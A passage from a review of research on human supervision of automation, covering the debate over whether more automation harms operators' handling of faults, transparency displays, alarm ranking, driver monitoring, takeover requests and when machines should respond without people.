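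Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using data from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear plant. The data came from a 2002 experiment by the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. Eight crews of three worked through plant procedures by hand and with three increasing degrees of computer support.

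Each session began with a routine test of the pressure relief system that lasted about half an hour. During the test, one relief valve stuck open, and the operators were supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. Later the researchers introduced another disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Both brought the relief system back into use, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again. A valve of the same kind had started the loss of coolant at Three Mile Island.

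More automation had no detectable effect on how quickly or how well the crews handled the fault, or on their workload. Their awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reports two other experiments with similar results. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the response to failures. But the sample was very small, and most participants were engineers who worked alone. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped it through system failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators might have been out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson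 and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. However, the experiment had no condition with less automation for comparison.

### Was the simulator study a fair test?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues welcomed a study with professionals but rejected its conclusion. Endsley largely agreed with them in 2024, and Jamieson and Skraaning replied to both.

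The simplest objection is that eight crews are too few. If the true difference between two degrees of automation were half the standard deviation of that difference across crews, a standard test with eight crews would detect it only about 23% of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the original study might have had too little statistical power. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which they calculated raised the power to 94%, and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely, but the study could still have missed an effect smaller than the one assumed in the power calculation.

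The awareness measure is harder to defend. After each scenario, the operators rated the importance of eight process measurements, and the researchers scored how closely these ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, people may have worked out what puzzled them during it. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve was a recurring problem operators had to keep in mind throughout, and that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control. They also thought it unfair to reject their measure while accepting a meta-analysis that had inferred awareness from errors.

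The last point is fair, but the rise in scores is still weak evidence that automation improved awareness, because a questionnaire about importance tests general knowledge of the plant at least as much as knowledge of its present state. Without those scores, the study has no good evidence that automation either improved or reduced awareness.

The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation increased, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the automation. These differences were statistically clearer than those in the awareness scores (F = 5.12 and 14.69, compared with 2.68). Wickens and colleagues thought the study had given the ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Both could be partly right. Operators who feel out of the loop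 may compensate by watching the plant more closely, which would maintain their performance but take more effort. However, the workload ratings did not show this extra effort.

Endsley also argued that the faults were too similar. All four scenarios involved a relief valve that stuck open, so after the first one the crews were probably expecting trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the solution was far from obvious and that some crews never found it. They had also randomised the order of the conditions, which keeps practice from systematically favouring one degree of automation. But randomising doesn't make later failures as surprising as the first, which people usually handle worse. Many of the laboratory experiments behind the lumberjack effect also used repeated failures, so they have the same weakness.

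The study also had no measure of routine performance. It could therefore test only half of the predicted trade-off.

A more basic disagreement is over what would count against the hypothesis. Endsley says it describes a probability, so a few experiments without the effect do not refute it. On this view, the harm should be worse when other tasks compete for attention and smaller when a display makes the automation easy to follow, as the Halden display may have done. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model, as its supporters state it, predicts harm from more automation in general, and that the operators did have several problems to handle at once. Endsley is right that a tendency can have exceptions, but if supporters explain each missing effect afterwards by pointing to some favourable condition, no result could count against the hypothesis. They would need to say beforehand in which control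 rooms they expect the effect and how large it should be.

Neither side has shown what happens in real control rooms. The meta-analysis gives some evidence of a trade-off, but mostly from students doing simple tasks. The simulator study makes a large trade-off unlikely for one kind of procedure in one kind of plant.

### What counts as an automation failure?

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, which started a separate debate. The valve was broken, but the computerised procedure system was working as designed. They argued that more help from a working computer may well make a broken valve easier to deal with, but the study could not show what happens when the computer itself fails or gives bad advice.

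Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve had stopped the automation too, because the next step of the procedure required conditions that the relief system no longer met. Endsley agreed with them on this point and accepted the fault as typical of many real automation failures. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule*. Operators care about what the automation does for them and regard any loss of that help as a failure, even when it comes from a sensor that an engineer may not count as part of the automation.

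Skraaning and Jamieson developed the argument in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They think it is too narrow to count only failures of the support system itself, and too broad to count every misunderstanding between a person and a machine. They distinguish three kinds of failure, which accidents described earlier can illustrate:

| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
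| Elementary | A part of the automation breaks or stops | FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped |
| Systemic | The automation follows its design but receives wrong data or conflicts with another system | MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor |
| Interaction breakdown | The operator cannot tell what the automation is doing or why | The stall warning on flight 447 stopped when the measured speed fell too low |

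The narrow definition would exclude the 737 MAX crashes, which is a strong reason to reject it. But having more categories of failure is useful only if people respond differently to each, and Endsley saw no evidence that they do. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, another contribution to the 2024 debate, expresses doubt that classifying failures helps directly in preventing them.

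An experiment that Cooke describes in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* suggests that how well people cope can depend on the kind of failure, even within the same task. Teams of three operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets. One member of each team secretly worked for the researchers and posed as an AI teammate. When a display stopped showing location information, the two real participants worked around the problem by passing each other the information they needed. When the supposed AI misunderstood a request, they could succeed only by repeating it, and many teams gave up and moved on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants assumed that they were at fault, because an AI ought to know the task better than a beginner. The experiment did not test Skraaning and Jamieson's categories.

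Most experiments cover few of these possibilities. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 automation failures from driving research and found only two studies with a systemic failure. The typical driving experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases like MCAS, in which the automation keeps working but acts on false information.

The distinction also helps explain why the two sides disagree. When the computer gives wrong advice, an operator who has left more of the decision to it has more to reconstruct, but more automation may help when a valve breaks and the computer still works. A study of plant faults with a working computer therefore cannot refute a claim about computer failures, and a designer who is mainly worried about plant faults should not assume that the lumberjack effect applies.

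The degree of automation is also hard to measure outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined a 1998 Halden experiment in which experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to check these classifications by calculating how often and for how long the plant's automatic controllers, protections and programs had been active, compared with manual work. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. They also cite a report for the FAA that several airlines had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots, then dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic thrust and other functions on and off in different combinations. The lumberjack effect is hard to apply to a cockpit if nobody can say which of two combinations is more automated.

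### Experiments from 2025

Two newer experiments at the University of Western Australia used simulated air traffic control, where it is easier to tell which system does more. In both, the lower degree of automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close and left people to decide what to do. The higher degree resolved the conflicts by changing an aircraft's altitude. The two degrees therefore fall on either side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed.

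In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) assigned 102 students to a lower degree of automation and 102 to a higher degree. The automation missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, and the lower-degree group resolved these faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. That group had also been resolving conflicts by hand throughout, while the other had mostly watched the computer do it, so recent practice may account for some of the difference. Students in both groups resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a higher workload than usual. The workload finding complicates the case for less automation, which generally leaves people with more work.

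In the other experiment, with 192 participants, the automation failed only once, which is closer to real life. When it failed, people who had only the highlighting, the lower degree of automation, missed the conflict more often than people who had only the automatic resolution. The difference in miss rates was 42 percentage points.

The researchers concluded that people had relied on the highlights to decide where to look. An aircraft pair without a highlight looks safe, so people had little reason to examine it. Those with automatic resolution had no highlights, and more of them found the conflict. Skitka's students similarly waited for an aid to alert them to each event.

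Two further groups had both the highlights and automatic resolution. In one, only the automatic resolution failed, so the highlights still marked the conflict, and people noticed it 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had automatic resolution alone. In the other, both systems failed, and the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than in the group with automatic resolution alone.

One experiment measured how quickly people resolved a conflict, and the other measured whether they noticed it at all. Together they suggest that the degree of automation does not reliably predict how people will handle a failure unless we also know which task the machine has taken over. Highlighting kept people in practice at resolving conflicts but gave them a reason to stop searching for them. A designer who limits the computer to giving information, as under the proposed boundary, still has to consider how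 the operator would notice if some of that information were missing.

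## What keeps operators aware, or helps them recover awareness faster?

An operator who takes over has to notice the fault, understand it, predict its course and correct it. Help with one step may not help with the next. The stall warning on Air France flight 447 was loud and continuous, but the crew did not identify the stall. Designers have proposed remedies for every step, but most experiments measure awareness, workload or preference while the automation works. Far fewer measure how well people deal with a failure.

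### Displays that show what the automation is doing

Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. It should help operators understand and predict. In the airliner with the failing left engine, a transparent autopilot might show that it is holding altitude and correcting for weak thrust on the left, and that the aircraft will stall in four minutes if nothing changes.

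Some of the best evidence comes from air traffic control, where the usual radar screen shows traffic from above and makes climbs and descents hard to picture. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments in which 48 people with air traffic control experience received computer advice on keeping aircraft apart. Half also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes. The advice was correct for several blocks of trials, then sent an aircraft towards another one nearby. At this first failure, people without the side view did much worse than they had with correct advice. Performance fell much less among those with the side view, who also answered more SAGAT questions correctly.

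Each person can have only one first failure, so the comparison uses only about 24 outcomes per group, and chance could easily shift the difference by ten percentage points. The side view also showed the traffic rather than the computer's reasoning, so people could check the advice against independent information. An explanation of the advice might have left out the same aircraft as the advice.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on transparency with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of automation that acts on single components, such as controllers, protections and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. In the third, a computer carried out whole procedures, and dedicated displays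 of its activity did not produce the same benefit.

The computer in the third experiment worked more like a software agent, and evidence on agents is generally weak. In the best-known model of agent transparency, developed for the US military, an agent should show its goals and actions, then its reasons, then the results it expects. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviews the tests of this model. Extra information only sometimes improved performance as predicted. Its effects on awareness were small or absent, and several studies did not report awareness results. The results are also hard to compare because researchers put different information into displays that supposedly followed the same model.

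Transparency can reduce awareness. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once on a computer, while a program estimated their workload and either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. When a display explained the automation's state and reasons, workload was higher and scores for comprehension and projection were lower than in sessions without the explanations, although transparency should improve both scores. A likely reason is that the aviators had to read the explanations when they were already busy.

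Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such explanations by default and offering them on demand. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), a study of people controlling uninhabited vehicles, only partly supports this idea. Some operators in the study could choose how much the system explained. More transparency helped people judge when to use the automation, but operators who chose the level were no more accurate than those with a fixed one. The two studies may disagree about the value of transparency because the tasks differed. People need reasons when deciding whether to accept a recommendation, but they mainly need time when handling four tasks at once.

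Designers can spare operators extra reading during the task by explaining the automation beforehand. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this in a simplified ship collision-avoidance task. Participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better if their instructions explained which features of the situation it used. Following the advice more often helps only when the advice is right, so this result does not show that participants got better at catching the aid's mistakes.

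Some engineers try to make technology so unobtrusive that users never notice it, which in computer networking is called "transparent" technology. Skraaning and colleagues interpret MCAS on the 737 MAX as automation of this kind, and cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers hid it on purpose. Hidden automation takes none of the operator's attention while it works, but the operator may have no mental model of it when it fails.

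### Trends and control effort

Automatic control can mask a failure by correcting for it, so another remedy is to display the correction. A bar might show how much of its available movement the autopilot is using to keep the wings level. This should help operators notice the fault earlier, and a trend line helps them predict how long they have:

time left = (limit − present correction) / rate at which the correction is growing.

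In the earlier example, a steadily worsening fault pushed an autopilot to its limit after five minutes. One minute after the fault began, the bar would be at 20% and rising by 20 percentage points a minute, so the autopilot would reach its limit in another four minutes.

The estimate can dangerously overstate the time left when a fault accelerates. Suppose the correction grows with the square of time and again reaches its limit after five minutes. After one minute it is at 4% of the limit, and the formula gives 12 minutes when four remain. Halfway through, the formula gives 3 minutes 45 seconds when 2 minutes 30 seconds remain. A plotted curve would at least let the pilots see the line bending upwards, which they couldn't see from a single number.

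Skraaning and Jamieson's first two experiments are the closest evidence for displays of this kind, because they showed operators what individual controllers were doing. They tested several kinds of this information together, so they do not show how much a control-effort bar or a trend line would help by itself.

### Grouping and ranking alarms

During an alarm flood, operators need help finding the alarm that identifies the cause. In the earlier example of a failed power supply, finding the right alarm among 40, at five seconds each, took about 100 seconds on average. Suppose a computer moves the eight alarms it ranks as most important to the top, and the right one is among them 90% of the time. The average search then takes about 32 seconds.

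In the other 10% of cases, ranking slows the operator, who reads all eight top alarms first and needs about 122 seconds on average. If the computer hides the other 32 alarms instead of moving them down the list, the operator may never find the cause. Designers rank alarms according to the faults they foresee, so these cases are likely to include the unfamiliar faults for which operators most need help. It therefore seems wise to keep the full chronological list easy to access.

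Alarms can also chatter, switching on and off repeatedly because a measurement hovers around its limit. If a tank's alarm starts at 80°C, engineers can stop the chatter by letting it clear only below 77°C. They can also make the alarm wait until the temperature has stayed high for a few seconds, but the wait uses part of the time budget.

These calculations show why alarm design should matter, but not how much a particular scheme would improve a crew's response.

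### Returning work to the operator

Adaptive automation changes how much work the machine does as conditions change. It can take over work when the operator is overloaded, or return work so that the operator checks the system more often and understands its state better. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that this approach generally improved task performance but had mixed effects on awareness and workload. Only one study had directly tested whether it helps people deal with failures.

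Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published that study in 1996. Non-professionals flew a simple simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. Some periodically had to monitor the engines themselves, either on a fixed schedule or until they performed well enough, while others always had the automation do it. After a period of manual monitoring, people were about 66% better at detecting the automation's failures. If that is a relative gain, it would raise a detection rate of 33%, as in the 1993 experiment with constant automation, to about 55%, which would still leave nearly half of the failures undetected.

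It is hard to decide when to switch work between the operator and the computer. If the computer responds to poor performance, the operator gets help only after performance has dropped. Physiological signals might give an earlier warning, but they are noisy and can change very quickly. If the signal hovers around the threshold, work may pass back and forth between operator and machine. Switching can also disrupt whatever the person is doing. O'Hara and Higgins cite an experiment in which switching a computer aid on or off interfered with students' Tetris play.

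Operators generally prefer to choose when to switch between manual and automated control, an arrangement engineers call adaptable automation. In Vogl and colleagues' study, voluntary handoffs preserved the aviators' comprehension better than forced ones and led them to rely on the automation more appropriately. But an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory suggests that having this choice may not help during a fault.

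Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, had 16 laboratory staff run a simulated chemical plant and keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. Each person trained for a day, spent four days in the experiment, and used all four modes of control. Twice in each 20-minute session, either a pump lost flow without explicit warning or the automation failed.

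| Mode | How it worked | Seconds out of range in an ordinary minute | Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person did everything | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | The computer proposed actions, and the person could confirm or ignore them | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | The person chose which parts of the plant to automate | 0.8 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | The computer ran the plant, and the person could override it | 0.2 | 16.7 |

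The intermediate mode kept most of the benefit of automation and added little to the difficulties operators had after a fault. Its prompts also included an estimate of how soon a measurement would leave its range, so help with prediction may explain part of the result. Performance after faults was worse in the adaptable mode, perhaps because people who can hand over work tend to do so and then end up watching.

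Participants nevertheless liked the adaptable mode best. In their SART answers, they rated it the most stable and least complex, and said it left them the most spare attention. Choosing a mode by these self-ratings would have meant choosing the one with the second-worst record after faults. Scores on the factual questions hardly differed between modes. On the question about which measurements were out of range, the average score was 6.92 out of 7, partly because "none" was usually the right answer.

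Compared with manual control, full automation reduced the time out of range by 5.7 seconds per minute of normal operation but added 10.9 seconds after a fault. If every second out of range did equal harm, full automation would be the better choice whenever faults were more than about two minutes apart. In a real plant, however, a few seconds out of range during a fault may matter far more than many seconds slightly out of range in normal operation. People lost control of the simulated plant after about 13% of faults in automatic mode and 6% in manual mode, although one participant accounted for perhaps half of these losses.

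The experiment had only 16 participants and no significance tests, so the exact differences are uncertain. An earlier version, with 101 students who had an hour each, found no difference between the intermediate and adaptable modes. All the modes had the same alarms and trend lines, so the experiment does not show what those contributed.

Automating more and involving the operator less does not always reduce the operator's workload. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of automating emergency procedures in a nuclear control room simulator. In one, the computer acted only if the operator agreed; in the other, it acted unless the operator objected. The second sometimes led to faster responses, but in some scenarios it increased workload and the feeling of time pressure, especially in simpler tasks.

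### Watching the driver's eyes and hands

Driver monitoring is meant to keep drivers watching the road. A camera tracks the driver's eyes or head, or sensors in the steering wheel detect the driver's hands, and the car reminds the driver to pay attention when they seem distracted. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this on a test track in Sweden and got troubling results.

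In two experiments, 76 people spent 30 minutes supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed while following another vehicle. They got reminders when they looked away too much, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The automation did not react, and 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

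At 70 km/h, the car's top speed in the test, drivers had to brake hard within about 1.7 seconds of the object reappearing. But the object had been visible for about three seconds earlier in the approach, and most drivers avoided it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed the same drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021) and found that the hands-on-wheel rule made no difference to how people responded. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. About 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

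The main problem for these drivers was therefore prediction. They saw the object but were wrong about what the car would do, and neither a gaze camera nor a steering sensor can detect that error. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, and a crash may have changed how they remembered it. Drivers on a test track may also have assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe.

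Drivers can also learn to work around reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to this kind of automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car measured attention only by slight movements of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a flashing light and a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

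The study recorded 3,858 reminder events and 16 lockouts. Over the month, drivers responded faster and let fewer reminders escalate, but they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. They had apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. It would be harder to fool a camera-based monitor by nudging the wheel, but even a driver who looks at the road may not be ready to act, as the Swedish drivers show.

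Monitoring must also be tolerable, because a driver who switches it off gets no benefit. In Cox, Teoh and Cicchino's *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (2025), a survey of 3,475 owners, 87% said they used the camera system on most or all drives. Another option is to let drivers make small steering corrections without switching off the automation. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars allow this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Both results come from surveys, so they show what drivers accept and intend to do, not how they respond to a hazard.

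A more radical approach is to make the computer the backup. *Adaptive automation*, a paper on distracted driving, describes a system in which the person drives and the computer takes over when the driver looks away. If the car instead drove itself and forced a distracted driver to take control, it would hand the task to someone who was not watching the road.

### Better takeover requests

A takeover request should help the operator notice the need to act, and an earlier request leaves more time for every later step. Drivers given 50 seconds' warning controlled their speed better than drivers given five seconds. But the automation can give extra warning only if it can predict the problem, and drivers may not use the extra time well.

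In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) varied the design of takeover requests in two simulator studies. One, with 29 drivers, compared a head-up warning in the driver's line of sight with one on a tablet beside the wheel. The other, with 37 drivers, gave 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice. The researchers suggest longer notice and a head-up warning when the surroundings are complex and there is no immediate hazard, and shorter notice and the tablet for hazards in simple surroundings.

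The advice about shorter notice before a hazard goes beyond the evidence. The study that varied the length of notice had no hazards, and the one with hazards always gave seven seconds' notice. The two studies also defined complexity differently. City roads counted as complex in one because traffic was heavy, and as simple in the other because speeds were lower.

Some drivers in the study of notice waited until their time had run out. Mueller and colleagues' Tesla drivers learned to use the early stages of a reminder in a similar way. A staged takeover request, which starts gently and becomes more urgent, might therefore startle people less but also teach them to ignore the first stage. Designers could prevent this by using the early stage to tell drivers what to look at, not only that something is coming.

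A sound from the direction of the hazard might show operators where to look without requiring them to read anything. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* argues that a warning should guide attention to a specific place, because knowing that a hazard exists may not be enough for a safe takeover.

The same problem arises on ships when a person on shore has to take over by remote control. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe operator actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose displays that estimate the operator's state and adjust their explanations to it. These displays would depend on the kind of estimates that Smith and colleagues considered too inaccurate for real-time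 use.

### Practising faults

Practice should help operators diagnose faults, choose a response and get its size and timing right. In the Idaho experiment, the plant was out of range for an average of 15.1 seconds in the minute after a fault on the first day and 8.1 seconds on the fourth. The day before the experiment began, all the participants had passed a test in which they controlled the plant for ten minutes without a shutdown, but the test included no faults, so passing it did not mean they were ready for one.

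They also got better at ordinary operation over the four days, so some of the gain was general skill at running the plant. The same kinds of fault kept recurring, so the result shows that people improve with familiar faults, but not whether they would cope better with a new one. The crew of flight 447, for example, had practised stalls, but only in very different conditions.

Varied training might transfer better. O'Hara and Higgins cite a 2003 study in which trainees learned to run a simulated methanol plant mainly by hand, mainly with high automation, or with a mixture of levels. Those who trained with the mixture best understood what the automation did, although understanding automation is not the same as handling its failure. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* recommends unpredictable and varied simulator scenarios for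 pilots because they could reduce the fear that makes startle worse.

Telling people about faults is easier than having them practise, but it may not be enough. All 76 of the Swedish drivers had received instructions on the car's limits, and 60 had classroom training. The examples included objects in the lane, which the drivers later met. The instructions did not prevent every crash, and because every driver received them, the experiments cannot show whether they prevented any.

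Practice on the real system also has a drawback. In the Idaho plant, something was out of range for about six seconds of an ordinary minute under manual control, and for almost no time under full automation. A simulator avoids this problem and can safely include severe faults, but it takes operators away from work and can only reproduce faults that someone has thought of.

### Which remedies help after a fault?

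| Remedy | Performance after a fault or hazard | Awareness, behaviour or preference |
|---|---|---|
| An independent view of the situation | Smaller loss when computer advice first failed (Wickens) | Higher awareness scores |
| Explanations from the automation | Unclear | Mixed, with lower awareness and higher workload among Army aviators (Vogl and colleagues) |
| Control-effort displays, trend lines and alarm grouping | Unclear for each one separately | Crews performed better with displays of component-level automation (Skraaning and Jamieson) |
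| Periodic manual monitoring | Better detection of automation failures in one study (O'Hara and Higgins) | Mixed for adaptive automation in general |
| Computer proposes, operator confirms | Nearly as good as manual control (Le Blanc and colleagues) | Little difference in awareness scores |
| Operator chooses what to automate | Worse than manual or intermediate control (Le Blanc and colleagues) | Participants rated it best |
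| Reminders about eyes and hands | 28% still crashed (Victor and colleagues) | Eyes stayed on the road, but new users looked away more over a month (Mueller and colleagues) |
| Earlier takeover requests | Unclear for unexpected faults | Better speed control after planned handovers |
| Practice with faults | Better control after familiar faults (Le Blanc and colleagues) | Varied training improved understanding of the automation |

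The remedies with the best results after a fault gave people independent information or kept them doing part of the work. Each result comes from one or two small experiments, mostly with people who were not professional operators of the system they controlled. A designer could reasonably start with these remedies, but would still need to test them with the system's own operators and a fault they do not expect.

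## When should the machine handle the fault without a person?

Better displays and training can help operators recover sooner, but some faults leave too little time for anyone to respond. Under Bainbridge's rule, the machine should shut a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap. Otherwise, people can respond if the process can wait several minutes. If a dangerous failure can develop within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build the process without one.

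For slightly slower failures, Bainbridge thought operators could gain time by using responses they had practised until they no longer had to think about them. Operators would need frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and engineers would need to understand the possible failures well enough to make sure the responses covered every category. If the response takes more separate actions than a person can perform in time, the machine should do some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

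### Planning for the slowest operators

To apply the rule, a designer has to compare the time budget with the time people need. The average is the wrong figure to use, because the harm comes from the operators who are slower than average. For the magazine readers in the Department for Transport simulator study, the lognormal estimate that put about 5% of them over ten seconds gives these shares for other time budgets:

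| Time budget | Drivers who take control too late |
|---|---|
| 4.3 seconds (the average) | 37% |
| 10 seconds | 5% |
| 16 seconds | 1% |
| 26 seconds | 0.1% |
| 40 seconds | 0.01% |

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for more than a third of these drivers. Reducing that to one in 10,000 would require about nine times the average. The last two rows are extrapolations, since nobody in the study took longer than 24.4 seconds. A real driver might take longer, for example if asleep. Drivers also tend to take control before they understand the traffic, so a budget that gave them time to understand it would have to be longer.

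How small the share of late operators needs to be depends on how well the machine would do instead. For each real fault, the designer can compare

expected harm with a person = P(person is late or wrong) × harm of an unanswered fault

with

expected harm with a machine = P(machine fails to respond) × harm of an unanswered fault + false activations per real fault × harm of a false activation.

Suppose people fail to respond to 5% of faults and the machine to 0.1%, but the machine also responds unnecessarily 20 times for every real fault. Automation is then safer only if an unnecessary response does less than about 1/400 of the harm of an unanswered fault. A fast and reliable machine can therefore be the wrong choice if its response is itself dangerous.

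### Nuclear reactors

Bainbridge's example of a process too fast for people was the pressurised water reactor. Its protection system compares measurements such as power, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system trips the reactor by releasing the control rods, which drop into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. An unnecessary trip costs the owner money but seldom endangers anyone, so there is a strong case for automating the trip.

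Engineers also have to decide how soon after a trip they can rely on the operators. Safety analyses commonly assume that the operators do nothing useful for an initial period, often between 10 and 30 minutes, depending on the country and the design. During that time, the automatic systems must keep the plant safe alone. Most crews would act much sooner, but the period is meant to cover the slowest ones.

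The convention does not protect the plant from operators who do the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island, the reactor tripped and the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators reduced the cooling within minutes. Half an hour is also not always enough for a diagnosis, and that crew needed more than two hours to stop the leak.

The accident also shows why stopping a process may not make it safe. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of full power just after the reactor shuts down and more than 1% an hour later. Without cooling, that is enough to melt the core.

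### Fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes on its web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS to prevent them. According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the terrain, and starts a recovery at the last instant.

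The machine should act on its own when the person cannot respond to a warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 pilot who passed out during a training manoeuvre. The aircraft's automatic system detected the coming crash, took control and rolled the aircraft upright, and the pilot survived.

The system waits so long because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, says the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision. Suppose an aircraft is diving at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 250 m/s, losing 125 metres of height a second. If it pulls up with a net acceleration of four times gravity, it loses about 210 metres before it levels out. An automatic system can therefore wait until the aircraft is a little more than 210 metres above the ground. A warning for a pilot who needs two seconds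 to react would have to come at about 460 metres, and a pilot who was flying low deliberately would hear it often.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An earlier AFRL count, starting in September 2014, was 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts come from the system's developers, but they are fairly believable because the system activates only when the pilot has almost no time left to recover. Counts of saves leave out unnecessary activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it is hard to judge AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

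Avoiding the ground suits a machine because pulling up is nearly always the right response when the ground is close. An unnecessary pull-up is also usually less dangerous than what MCAS did on the 737 MAX, where it pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. But Auto GCAS depends on its map and GPS position, so it could miss a tower that isn't on the map.

### Ten seconds in an automated car

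Most takeovers in a car are less urgent. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed at up to 130 km/h. The car may do this only on roads that separate the two directions of traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The driver has to stay belted in the seat and be able to take over. To check that the driver is available, the car monitors signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it does not detect at least two kinds within 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver still does not respond, it issues a takeover request within 15 seconds of the warning.

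A takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration and become more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², a little over half as hard as in an emergency stop.

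The ten-second rule sets the earliest time the car may start this manoeuvre, and the driver can still take over while the car slows down. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres during nine seconds of braking, so the driver has about 19 seconds before it stops. If the magazine readers' times are typical, about 5% of requests would lead to the manoeuvre, but only about 0.5% would end with a stopped car, or about 50 a day in a fleet that issued 10,000 requests a day.

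If a collision is imminent during those seconds, the car itself, not the driver, has to brake or swerve. If the need for a handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car has to request it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, that means at least 520 metres before the exit.

The backup is least dependable after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault. The car may then start the manoeuvre at once, but the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet the usual requirements. Drivers can also end the machine's protection too soon. During a takeover request, the car may hand over control once the driver is holding the wheel and is either looking at the road or mirrors or facing the driving task. A driver can meet this test without understanding why the car issued the request.

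### When stopping is dangerous

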